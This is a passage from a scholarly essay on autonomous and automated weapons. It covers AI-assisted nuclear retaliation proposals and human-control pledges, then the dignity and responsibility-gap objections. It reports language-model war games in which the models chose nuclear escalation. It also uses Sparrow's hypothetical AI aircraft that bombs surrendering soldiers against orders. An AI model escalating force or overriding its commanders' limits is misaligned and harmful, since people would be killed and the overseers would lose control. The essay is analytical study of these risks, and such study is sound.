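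A system that operates only in a crisis has fewer hours in which to go wrong, but an error in those hours is more dangerous. Two governments on the edge of war may already be jamming each other's radios, and an accident at a nuclear base would look more like an attack. Petrov's first reason for doubting the alarm would also be weaker. According to Podvig, Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That was a sensible aim, but nobody could have checked by experiment whether they had met it. The Soviet record does not help either, because it rests mostly on memoirs and interviews.

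### The 2019 proposal

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who taught and wrote about deterrence, proposed in 2019 that the United States consider an automatic system of its own. They argue that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, are shrinking the time a president would have to respond to an attack. Warning of a Soviet missile used to come about half an hour before impact, but with a hypersonic cruise missile the president may have six minutes at most.

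Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Artificial intelligence would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described this as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button, which is fair, although the system could choose only from the president's list. Lowther and McGiffin stress that the system would do much more than a dead man's switch, because it would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

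That difference makes the proposal riskier than Perimeter. The reserve command post had to wait until bombs had gone off, so a faulty satellite alone could not have triggered the system. A machine that responds to its assessment of an incoming threat depends on the sort of data that caused false alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

Lowther and McGiffin discuss three alternatives: making US forces better able to survive a first strike, adopting a policy of striking first on intelligence of an imminent attack, or stationing missiles close to enemies to put them under the same pressure. They object that the first would mean accepting many American deaths before any response. But an automatic response would not save those people either, unless it prevented the attack or destroyed missiles the enemy had not yet fired. They admit that artificial intelligence fails often and that it cannot learn nuclear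 war by practice, as it learned the board game Go. They also say that their main concern is not which option the country chooses.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet*, replied that the threat had not changed much. Russia's new hypersonic glider is slower over long distances than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives a president more time to respond, even if he cannot tell where it will land. Russia's nuclear torpedo cannot reach a bomber base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could surprise Washington, but they already could during the Cold War.

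O'Brien's better argument is that an enemy would have every reason to feed the machine false data before a war and to destroy its sensors and communications once the war had begun. Unlike a Go program, which has the position of every stone, a nuclear command system would have to determine whether a silent radar station was broken, jammed or destroyed. If its designers made it cautious enough to tolerate such gaps in its data, it would no longer guarantee the fast response it was built to provide.

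There are also cheaper ways to make retaliation certain. O'Brien mentions mobile command posts, an aircraft that could keep the president in the air for longer, and submarines carrying a letter of last resort. In Britain, the prime minister writes this letter to tell the submarine's commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. The prime minister decides in advance, but a person still has to read the letter and act on it, and the submarine can wait for days while its crew make sure that the war is real. For a country with missiles at sea, this removes most of the case for an automatic system. In 2019 General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's centre for artificial intelligence, also rejected automatic retaliation. He said he was as keen as anyone to use AI across the department, except in nuclear command and control.

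### Promises to keep humans in charge

In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. It made a similar commitment with Britain and France that year in a paper for the review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The White House reported that Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) take such statements as a sign that nuclear states share a preference for keeping artificial intelligence out of launch decisions.

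The Lima statement is politically important, but it creates no legal duty and no means of checking compliance. It also does not define human control, so Lowther and McGiffin could say that the president in their proposal exercises control by approving the list of responses. An American defence law passed the following month is clearer. It establishes a national policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This seems to exclude a machine that needs no further human action.

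In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating artificial intelligence into nuclear command systems, which urged nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control. The United States and Russia voted against it. The American vote does not undo American policy, but it suggests that governments prefer to word their own commitments.

All of these commitments still allow a machine to produce the warning that a human acts on, as one did for the Patriot crew who shot down a British aircraft in 2003. The commitments also do not cover non-nuclear retaliation. Dubber and Lazar worry about a "cyber dead hand", software that would attack an enemy's electricity, fuel or water supply if its own government were cut off or destroyed. They think it would appeal especially to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons, and that states might deploy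 it before testing it properly.

### Speed in conventional war

Like a doomsday machine, autonomous weapons might deter a conventional attack because an enemy cannot hope that anyone will hesitate to retaliate. Horowitz's "When Speed Kills" (2019) explains why they might also make a crisis more dangerous. If a government fears that machines could defeat its forces before its commanders can react, it has a reason to strike first or to give its own machines more freedom. Its commanders may then have less time to notice and stop a mistake. Horowitz had earlier compared the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another drove American share prices down within minutes. However, a stock exchange can suspend trading and cancel the worst trades afterwards, while missile strikes cannot be reversed.

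Horowitz also notes that much of a weapon's autonomy lies in its software, which an adversary cannot see. This is a problem for the deterrence argument. A navy could announce that its patrol boats will fire on any ship that crosses a certain line and that nobody can call them off. The other side might suspect that an officer ashore can still stop the boats, and cross the line to find out. If the announcement was true, the boats would start a war that both governments wanted to avoid. To be believed, the navy would have to reveal how the boats work, which might show the enemy how to defeat them.

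In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND explored these problems with a wargame. Experts played out a future confrontation in East Asia that set China against the United States and its allies, with large numbers of autonomous systems on both sides. Some players changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve, much as the deterrence argument would predict. But the systems' speed also led to unintended escalation. The researchers concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, because an enemy who attacks a crewed force has to kill people and can expect a stronger reaction.

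This was a single game with invented technology, and its players knew they were in no real danger. It can show that a certain chain of events is possible and that intelligent people may fail to foresee it, but not how likely the chain is or whether the same signals would frighten a real government.

Researchers can run many more war games with language models than with human players. In "AI Arms and Influence" (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of nuclear powers against each other in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply under a deadline.

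Newer models have replaced all three, and repeating a game does not make it more realistic. Twenty-one games with the same rules mostly show how those models respond to those rules, and the effect of the deadline suggests that a different design could have produced a very different figure. It helps to have people play the same game, as Max Lamparth and colleagues did in "Human vs. Machine" (2024) with 214 national security experts and an earlier generation of models. They found considerable agreement between the experts and the models, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario.

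These results are a reason not to let a language model choose a response in a crisis, or even to rely on its advice without extensive testing. They have less bearing on a device like Perimeter, which would apply a fixed rule. A game would be more useful for such a device if people played the enemy. A navy that wanted to rely on automatic patrol boats could find out whether the opposing players noticed and believed the warning, and what they did when they were unsure.

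## Whether being killed by a machine violates human dignity

Many people think that a soldier suffers a special wrong, a violation of his dignity, when an autonomous weapon picks him out and kills him, even if he is liable to be killed and a human marksman would have shot him a minute later. Better sensors could not remove this wrong, so if the objection succeeds, it is one of principle. However, a human decision to kill does not always make a death more dignified. A missile that destroys a city kills whoever happens to be there, even if a general launched it himself.

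### What people mean by dignity

In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey points out that "dignity" has several meanings. One is a worth that all human beings have equally and cannot lose, which the German constitution calls inviolable. Another is the standing or self-respect that humiliation can take away. We use both senses when we say that camp guards robbed their prisoners of dignity and that the prisoners had a dignity nobody could take from them. Opponents of autonomous weapons mostly mean the inviolable kind. No weapon can destroy it, so their objection has to be that killing people with these weapons fails to treat them as their dignity requires.

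Many who argue that autonomous weapons violate human dignity take their account of dignity from Immanuel Kant. He held that persons have dignity because they can reason and choose their own ends, and that nobody may treat them merely as things to be used. Ariadna Pop replies in *Autonomous weapon systems* (ICRC, 2018) that this objection is not specific to autonomous weapons. According to Sharkey, Pop argues that any force that harms people interferes with their choices.

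Pop also considers an older idea, revived by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, that dignity is a high rank which modern societies extend to everyone. On this view, it might be degrading to be killed by something of lower rank. Pop observes that opponents do not argue this, and history gives the idea little support. Before the Revolution, French executioners beheaded nobles and usually hanged commoners. Reformers introduced the guillotine in 1792 partly to give every condemned person the quick death that had been a privilege of rank. They saw the machine as a way to treat people as equals, though a court still passed the sentence and an executioner still released the blade.

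The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, the main critic of the dignity objection, objects that people use "dignity" to mean all of morality or just to express revulsion. According to Sharkey, he ties dignity to a short list of individual rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated or treated merely as a means to other people's ends. On this account, autonomous weapons mainly threaten the dignity of civilians, who may live in constant dread of machines whose behaviour they cannot predict. Birnbacher worries less about soldiers, who know what war involves and may have been able to avoid it, though conscripts usually could not. But people also dread remotely piloted drones, so this harm does not depend on whether a human chooses the target.

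### The target as an object

Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn argue in "The Morality of Autonomous Robots" (2013) that to let a programmed machine "decide" to kill a human is "to abandon the concept of human dignity", because it treats a rational being as an object. They distinguish this from an accident in which a press crushes a factory worker, which does not wrong him in the same way because nobody set the press to kill him.

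A machine, however, has no attitudes, so it can no more look down on a man than a falling rock can. If anyone treats him as an object, it must be the person who sent the weapon, and whether she does depends on her reasons. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon against a mortar crew because they are shelling a town is responding to something they chose to do, whereas an engineer needs no reason of that kind to blow up a boulder. Johnson and Axinn could answer that the commander's reasons are not enough, because nobody applies them to the particular man who dies. They would then be demanding that a human make a decision about him.

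### A considered decision and a chance of mercy

Heyns (2017) thinks that the rights to life and dignity would forbid leaving the use of force entirely to autonomous weapons, even if they came to surpass human targeting and could save many lives. According to Sharkey, two of his reasons are that the choice of target is arbitrary without human deliberation, and that the target has no chance to appeal to anyone's humanity. Asaro also insists on human deliberation.

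The demand for individual judgement is easiest to understand in a courtroom. A judge who secretly tossed a coin would wrong the defendant even if the verdict were correct, because the defendant was entitled to have someone consider his case. An infantryman seldom considers the case of the person he kills. On Walzer's view, an enemy's uniform is enough to make him a legitimate target. On McMahan's view, the enemy's individual responsibility matters, but an infantryman cannot look into it during a firefight. If killing someone without individual judgement violates his dignity, then most killing in war does so.

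Making a named person responsible for an autonomous weapon would not satisfy the requirement to respect human life. Patrick Lin, writing for Defense One (2015), suggests that doing so might settle who owes compensation, even if it was unfair to that person. He thinks respecting human life is the harder requirement to meet.

The complaint about mercy is made on the target's behalf. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), the scholars of war Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz quote Heyns's remark that the target has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". The words "futile or not" suggest that Heyns cares about more than the target's chance of survival. A target who pleads with a human killer addresses the killer as another person, and this may matter to the target even if the killer shoots.

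Appeals to a human enemy sometimes succeed. In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. Its operators dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and it led him to the Ukrainian lines. An autonomous drone might have killed him. But the crew of a torpedoed ship and a man under artillery fire cannot plead with anybody either. MacIntosh adds that a suitably programmed machine might respond to a person's appeal, or hold fire until a human could consider his case. A weapon that reliably stopped when a man raised his hands would protect him better than an enemy who might or might not take pity, and he would not have to beg. It still could not take pity on someone who had not surrendered and spare him.

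### Respect between enemies

Sparrow bases his version on "War and Massacre" (1972), in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel tries to explain why some ways of fighting are wrong however useful they are. Nagel thinks even hostility must remain a relation between persons. Whatever we do to someone intentionally must be "aimed at him as a subject", and he should be able to recognise himself as the person we aim it at.

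This does not rule out killing in war. If a man is throwing grenades at you, you may fire a machine gun at him because he is endangering you. You may not distract him by shooting his wife and children nearby, because they threaten nobody and you would only be using them to get at him. The principle of distinction follows fairly naturally. A soldier who holds fire because the person in front of him is a civilian acknowledges her right not to be attacked, and so treats her as a fellow human being.

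Sparrow argues that this relation seems to be missing when an autonomous weapon attacks. The weapon is not a person and cannot acknowledge anybody's humanity. If it makes the decision, in a sense nobody has decided whether the target should live or die. Sparrow thinks this is what disturbs people about "killer robots". It would make the killing wrong no matter how reliably the weapon distinguished soldiers from civilians.

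He then points out the argument's weakness himself, which is that it treats the machine as the killer although no existing machine is a moral agent. We can equally well regard the machine as a tool an officer uses to kill, so the relation that matters is between her and the people she intends to kill. She does not know who they will be, but an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know who is there either, and when soldiers lay a mine, it is not yet settled whom it will kill. If they can respect their enemies while using these weapons, it is hard to see why the officer with the autonomous weapon cannot.

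Sparrow notes that the comparison may also make people more uneasy about missiles and mines. He also suggests that a machine might have just enough agency to come between the officer and her victims. The more its makers praise its ability to make complex decisions without her, the less plausible it is that it merely carries out her intention. But a tool is not an agent just because its effects are hard to predict. Someone who scatters nails on a road cannot tell whose tyre will burst, yet the nails do not come between him and the driver. Sparrow accepts that at least some of the weapons now being planned would have no agency.

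In Nagel's own examples, the morality of an attack depends on the reason for it. Suppose one autonomous weapon fires at whoever is firing a mortar, and another at men whose phone calls and movements resemble those of known insurgents. The first attacks a man because of the threat he poses, as Nagel requires. The second attacks him because he resembles insurgents, which is more troubling even if nineteen in twenty of the men it attacks are insurgents.

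A puzzle about evidence helps to explain why. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The chance that any given spectator got in without paying is 50.1 per cent, yet no court should make him pay on that ground, because the figure is not based on anything he in particular did. A man killed because he fits a pattern has a similar but much more serious complaint. He would have the same complaint if a human had decided to kill him for that reason, as American officers did when they used remotely piloted drones for "signature strikes", attacking people whose names they did not know because of how those people behaved.

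### Disrespect by convention

Sparrow argues that even if the machine is only a means of killing, it may be a disrespectful one. Nagel accepts that what counts as respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for him. Customs differ about what shows contempt. Herodotus tells how King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks, who burned their dead, what would persuade them to eat their fathers' bodies. He then asked some Indians, who ate their dead, what would persuade them to burn the bodies. Both groups were horrified. They shared a duty to honour the dead but disagreed about how to do it.

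Sparrow thinks that in present-day societies, sending a machine to kill people fairly clearly conveys that the sender regards them as vermin. This gives him an answer to people who say that the same missile causes the same death whether it comes from an autonomous aircraft, a remotely piloted drone or a crewed helicopter. An officer's means of killing is the whole system she sends, and using it can be insulting even if the wounds are identical.

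His evidence for the convention is thin. He cites a 2013 survey that found Americans very hostile to machines licensed to kill, and interprets this hostility as a belief that such killing would be disrespectful. Some respondents may just have feared that the machines would go wrong. If the wrong lies in what the killing expresses to the enemy, the enemy's customs should matter too. MacIntosh allows for this, saying that an army may do better at winning the peace if it respects its opponents' idea of dignity, and that it may even have a duty to take some risks for that purpose. Using the weapons might then insult one enemy but not another.

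Conventions also change, and Simpson and Müller expect this one to change. The idea of human dignity may also be less settled than it looks. In The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), the military ethicist Deane Baker writes that people in the contemporary West take the idea for granted, but he follows Remy Debes, who edited a history of the concept, in calling it tenuous and its historical roots shallow. Sparrow admits in a note that if the campaign for a ban fails, people may get used to autonomous weapons, as they did to artillery and submarines, and his argument "will eventually lapse". If the campaign succeeds, attitudes might still soften as people become familiar with robots in civilian life, but he suspects that outrage at machines killing people is more likely to grow. He also finds it unsettling that states would use a treaty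 to place weapons among the things evil in themselves, but answers that people have always argued about what belongs there. Many once thought chemical weapons legitimate, for example.

The objection is therefore neither clearly in-principle nor clearly contingent. It does not depend on how well the weapons work, but it could stop being true if people stopped believing it. Defenders of the weapons cannot dismiss it for that reason while people still believe it, just as a gesture can be insulting even though people might have given it another meaning.

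An insult of this kind could also be invisible. For example, if a patrol boat's gun could fire either by itself or on an operator's command, nobody watching it kill an enemy sailor could tell which mode it was in. The sailor might still have been wronged, since the judge who secretly tosses a coin also wrongs the defendant. But the invisibility is a problem for Nagel's requirement that the victim be able to recognise the attitude behind an attack, and for Sparrow's claim that the attack expresses contempt. It is odd to call something an insult if neither its victim nor any witness could notice it, although people in the navy that fired would know, and the insult might become public later.

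### Heller's criticism and a reply

Heller thinks it is a mistake to say that machines decide. In his view, an autonomous weapon only carries out targeting rules that people have given it. He compares it with older naval weapons, such as the CAPTOR mine, which launches a torpedo at passing submarines, and with "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at places where the enemy may be hiding. These soldiers do not know whom they might hit, either.

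In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Schwarz and Renic reply that a soldier who fires into a hedge still understands what it means to kill a human being, which a machine never can. That is true, but the commander who releases an autonomous weapon understands it too. To answer Heller, they would have to show that somebody must have this understanding at the moment of the strike, yet nobody need be thinking about a CAPTOR mine when it attacks. Their better point is that newer weapons would identify targets by much broader criteria and with far more autonomy, so a commander who understands what killing means may still have little idea whom the weapon will kill.

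Heller's main objection to arguments from duty or dignity is that they would forbid states to use autonomous weapons even if using them led to fewer civilian deaths and less needless suffering. Schwarz and Renic complain that he refuses to accept that such arguments have any force. They are right that his objection does not refute them. A ban on torture can also lead to deaths, but few people conclude that torture is compatible with dignity.

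Letting people die to respect someone's dignity is harder to defend here than in the case of torture. Suppose that an infantry attack would kill 50 enemy soldiers and ten civilians, and that autonomous weapons would kill the same 50 soldiers but only four civilians. If the army sends infantry for the sake of the soldiers' dignity, six more civilians die so that the soldiers are killed by humans rather than machines. Refusing to torture someone spares him a terrible experience, but these soldiers die either way. Death by machine would have to be a very grave indignity to justify the six extra civilian deaths. Schwarz and Renic doubt that the weapons would save anyone, but this is a separate argument.

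### Whether to rest a ban on dignity

Sharkey supports a ban and agrees that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. But she advises opponents not to rely on this argument alone, because people disagree about what dignity is and other weapons violate it too. On some views, war itself does. She grants that dignity makes a good rallying cry, but she finds arguments about competence most convincing. She thinks machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants, and she sees no good reason to expect them to learn to understand what is morally acceptable.

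*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* argues that opponents need to find a property that all lethal autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that is always inconsistent with human dignity. They have struggled to agree on one. This test is stricter than it needs to be, because an objection to autonomous weapons could be sound even if it also condemned mines. But someone who applies the objection to mines and artillery too can no longer say that autonomy makes the moral difference.

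Rosert and Sauer give nearly the opposite advice in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*. Campaigners against antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions successfully argued that these weapons do not distinguish civilians from soldiers. If campaigners make the same argument against autonomous weapons, they imply that the weapons become acceptable once they can tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer would therefore put dignity first. This is a sensible strategy, since the arguments Sharkey prefers could weaken as the technology improves, but it does not make the dignity objection any sounder.

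### MacIntosh's four cases

In reply to the dignity objection, MacIntosh doubts that being killed by a machine is any less dignified than being killed by a human, and he thinks it would sometimes be right to kill people this way even if it were. He points out that pain is always bad, but that you should still grab a hot doorknob to escape a burning building. His cases support one of these claims better than the other.

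In one example, the Islamic State is about to overrun your village, and your only defence is an automatic sentry gun. You would switch it on, but this shows only that saving the village outweighs the attackers' dignity. MacIntosh agrees, since he thinks using the gun would be right even if the attackers died an undignified death. Villagers with no other defence might also pour boiling oil on their attackers, but that would not show that boiling oil is a dignified way to die.

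In another case, you have lost a battle and will soon be captured. A machine can kill you quickly now, or a jihadist will behead you slowly later. Most people would choose the machine, partly because it is quicker. They would also be choosing their own death, unlike an enemy soldier under attack. If a comrade with a pistol offered an equally quick death, many people might prefer him. Choosing the machine over the beheading therefore shows that people will accept an indignity to avoid a worse death, if being killed by a machine is an indignity at all.

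MacIntosh also suggests that the dignity of a murdered person, or of the victim's family, may require the killer's death when only a machine can reach him. Many people would deny that vengeance restores anyone's dignity. Even if it does, the case shows at most that the victim's claim to dignity is stronger than the killer's. It also does not fit war well, since soldiers may not kill a prisoner to avenge what he did before his capture.

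The last case is about the executioner. If a monstrous person has to die, a decent person should perhaps not have to taint herself by killing him. Here too, the harm to her might outweigh an indignity to him. MacIntosh adds that denying such people a dignified death may be a fitting penalty. But it can only be a penalty if death by machine is less dignified, which MacIntosh doubts. The argument also assumes that people can forfeit their dignity, which anyone who thinks dignity is inviolable will reject.

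MacIntosh makes a comparison in passing that is more useful for showing that there is no indignity in being killed by a machine. If a supply drone dropped bottles of water in a desert, a man dying of thirst would take one without feeling insulted that a machine had picked him out for help. MacIntosh asks why harm should be different.

One answer is that we owe people a justification for harming them, but seldom for giving them water. Even a benefit can be insulting if it is supposed to show that someone has thought about us and nobody has. A widow might be hurt to learn that a machine had written and signed the commander's letter of condolence. Nagel would say that killing also has to express something to the person killed. This is plausible for an execution, but less so for a shell fired from ten miles away. The gunner has never thought about any of his victims. If they suffer no indignity,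 it is hard to see why the victims of a well-aimed autonomous weapon do.

### Why an impersonal death may be easier to bear

MacIntosh argues that a machine may sometimes allow a person more dignity than a human killer would. If a man is about to kill you, you may suffer both from the fear of death and from knowing that he could take pity on you and will not. You may also see contempt in his face. A machine has no contempt, and there is no point in pleading with it. MacIntosh compares this to dying in a natural disaster, which he thinks is more bearable for the same reason. He accepts that a human killer is sometimes preferable, and says he might prefer a gentle death at the hands of a loving spouse to one from an impersonal euthanasia machine.

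Heyns regards the lack of anyone to appeal to as part of the wrong, but MacIntosh's victim finds it a relief. The victim's reaction therefore supports the claim that death by machine need not be an indignity better than the four cases do. If some people could reasonably feel this way, then death by machine is not always worse for the victim than death at human hands.

But the comparison with a natural disaster is misleading, because somebody sent the weapon. If an enemy sets off an avalanche above a barracks, the men below have as much reason to resent him as if he had shot them. The victim of an autonomous weapon may likewise resent the commander who decided that he could die and was not there to see it. MacIntosh's argument also applies mainly to people who know for some time that they are about to die, such as captives. A soldier killed by a missile without warning has no time to find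 his death more or less bearable.

### Choosing victims by chance

MacIntosh thinks that some killings are morally better for being random. He imagines a room with a few people who must all be stopped to save many others. You could throw in a grenade, or you could move round the room at superhuman speed with a sack of shrapnel and push a piece into each person. Some pieces are big enough to kill, while others will maim or injure only temporarily. You have to use them all and decide who gets which. The injuries are the same either way, but pushing in the pieces seems much worse.

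A grenade would not reach everyone in a large open area. MacIntosh suggests that if information is poor and time is short, an army could get the same effect from an autonomous weapon that attacks targets of opportunity with grenade-like munitions. The commander's only morally questionable decision would be to release it. He writes that robots can "randomize and so democratize violence".

Pushing metal into someone's body is horrible however you chose him, so the shrapnel example doesn't test the choosing on its own. Suppose instead that an officer sees ten equally dangerous fighters on a screen and has to click on the ones who will die. This is still disturbing. She has no reason to kill one rather than another, and any reason that occurred to her, such as disliking a face, would be a bad one. MacIntosh seems right that she might do better to leave the choice to chance.

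MacIntosh limits his argument for randomness to targets who are equally liable. If you know that one man is a father, another a psychopath and a third unlikely to harm anyone in future, he thinks you should choose carefully, killing the psychopath and injuring the others only enough to get them out of the war. The case for randomness therefore weakens as weapons gather better information. Elsewhere he recommends autonomous weapons for their precision, since metal detectors, for instance, might show who is carrying a gun. A commander whose weapon can tell fighters apart in morally important ways should not let it choose among them at random.

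MacIntosh also doesn't separate two things that might make a lottery fair. The political theorist Peter Stone emphasises that a lottery keeps bad reasons out of a decision. The philosopher John Broome holds that when people have equal claims that can't all be satisfied, it is fair to give them equal chances. A well-run draw does both, but an autonomous weapon may well keep out bad reasons without giving people equal chances.

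Suppose twenty fighters are crossing a field and killing any five would stop their attack. In a fair draw, each would have a 1 in 4 chance of dying. The army instead sends an autonomous weapon that fires at the men its camera recognises first. Four are wearing pale jackets, which make them certain to be among the five. One of the other sixteen will also die, so each of them has a 1 in 16 chance. The men in pale jackets can fairly complain that the others had a better chance of surviving, even though the selection was impersonal and nobody bore them any ill will.

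People who are liable to be killed still have a claim to fairness. If only five deaths are necessary, fifteen of the fighters should live, and each has an equal claim to be among them. The draw is fair because it gives them equal chances. Its impersonality has separate benefits, since it protects the fighters from malice and spares the officer a choice that she has no good way to make.

Equal chances do not make a killing humane. In a Roman decimation, the soldiers of a disgraced unit drew lots and beat one man in ten to death. An army that wanted a fair selection could program a real random draw, even for a remotely controlled weapon. It would need autonomy only if the attack were too fast or too widely spread for an operator to carry out.

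### Cold violence

Renic and Schwarz see a danger in the same impersonality. They accept that angry and frightened soldiers commit atrocities, which is one reason people hope machines would behave better. But they think this reasoning leaves out what the philosopher Jonathan Glover calls "cold violence". In some of the worst episodes of history, people who felt no particular hatred for their victims sorted them into categories and killed them by routine.

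Renic and Schwarz look for processes that recur across systematic violence, from ordinary military organisation to mass murder. During the Boer War, the British commander Herbert Kitchener organised his sweeps like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Nazi camps, guards identified a prisoner's category by a coloured triangle. American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by body count, which gave their troops a reason to count any dead villager as an enemy. Renic and Schwarz say they do not regard autonomous weapons as morally equivalent to genocide.

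They take three such processes from the psychologist Herbert Kelman. *Authorisation* means that people stop judging an act for themselves because somebody with authority has approved it. *Routinisation* breaks the work into small repeated tasks, so people have fewer occasions to ask whether it is right. *Dehumanisation* means that people no longer see the victims as people to whom moral rules apply. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons encourage all three. Officers tend to defer to a computer that seems objective, the killing becomes a technical process, and the target appears only as a pattern of data.

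Some of this happens even when a human approves every attack. Schwarz and Renic cite a report on Maven, an American targeting system, in which operators could approve up to 80 targets an hour. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) builds on their work and on Kelman's, and warns of "moral deskilling", the loss of moral abilities that people no longer practise.

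More recently, standards slipped in the American drone programme. Officials first justified it as a way to kill confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but over time it killed many people of little importance. An intelligence source said that analysts stopped using their targets' names and called them "selectors". President Obama later said that the machinery had become too easy to use, and that he had to impose reforms to remind everyone that it "isn't target practice".

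These cases do not show that autonomy leads to atrocity, because people took part at every step. In Vietnam, the trouble came largely from treating too many people as potential enemies and rewarding units for high body counts. An army that gave an autonomous weapon a narrow category of target and set no quota would avoid both mistakes. But if the army defined the category too broadly, the weapon would apply it without exception. When American soldiers massacred hundreds of villagers at My Lai in 1968, a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and some of the surviving villagers and had the villagers flown out. The massacre supports Heller's low opinion of human soldiers, but Thompson's intervention is the kind of act that Renic and Schwarz fear losing.

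MacIntosh and his critics can both be right about impersonal killing. He asks how to make a single, already justified killing less terrible for the people involved. Renic and Schwarz worry about how people judge which killings are justified once killing has become easy. The guillotine illustrates both points. It gave each prisoner a quicker death than most earlier methods, and during the Terror it let a few executioners keep up with courts that condemned dozens of people in a day.

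Renic and Schwarz conclude that the indignity lies in how people are targeted rather than in their wounds. They argue that people should not be at the mercy of systems that cannot properly assess their moral worth, especially in cities and in operations against terrorists, where a weapon would need to do far more than recognise uniforms. Their objection is therefore weaker against a weapon that attacks tanks in open country, and would be weaker still if a commander could use the weapon against only a few targets at a time. The commander should also have someone who gains nothing from a high body count find out whom the weapon killed. In Vietnam, commanders received many body counts, but few came from people who were free to report that the dead were farmers.

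## Whether someone must be to blame for every wrongful death

An investigator may establish that an autonomous weapon killed a farmer and still be unable to say whose fault it was. Some critics think it is wrong to use a weapon that causes such deaths, even if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers. They call the problem a responsibility gap, a term from an article mostly about civilian machines.

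### Machines that nobody fully controls

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the user through the operating manual. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

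Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, in a sandstorm and with a 20-minute delay, and who may lose it in a hole through no fault of his own. Matthias then imagines that the vehicle learns to choose its own route from stored images of the ground and records of how hard each stretch was to cross. If it drives into a hole, the technician gave no command that took it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Similarly, a lift that learns the traffic in an office tower may leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. Matthias says there is a responsibility gap when nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

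Matthias admits in a note that the lift's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. The same could be true of people who supply or release a weapon they cannot fully predict. The machines he describes also err partly because they learn by trial and error while in use. An army can prevent such learning by freezing a weapon's software before release, as Wood recommends. Engineers still could not read what a neural network has learned, but they could measure how often it goes wrong. Matthias thinks such a statistic does not help, because it cannot rule out a particular error. He does not conclude that people should give up learning machines, and he considers doing so unrealistic.

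### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, does draw such a conclusion for war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It has not mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it wanted revenge for robots the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom we should try instead, and argues roughly as follows:

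1. An army may use a weapon only if it is typically possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers are not responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. The commander who sent it is not responsible either.
4. The weapon itself cannot be responsible.
5. There are no other plausible candidates.
6. An army therefore may not use such weapons.

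Sparrow defends the requirement that someone be responsible for deaths in war as a minimal form of respect for the enemy. The relatives of a person killed are entitled to know who was responsible for the killing and the reasons for it, and nobody can prosecute a war crime without a culprit. He accepts that in any war some deaths are accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that make this the norm.

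The designers would be at fault if they had been careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, the army takes on the responsibility by using it anyway. The weapon may also have learned to make choices that its designers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow thinks blaming them for these choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

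Armies would prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when a shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence but don't determine what it does, so he thinks punishing the commander for its choices would be unfair.

People could dock the machine's wages, lock it up or destroy it. Sparrow thinks this would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that moved us as human suffering does. We would then owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will suffer in this way. If one did, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and the army would gain nothing morally by sending it in a soldier's place.

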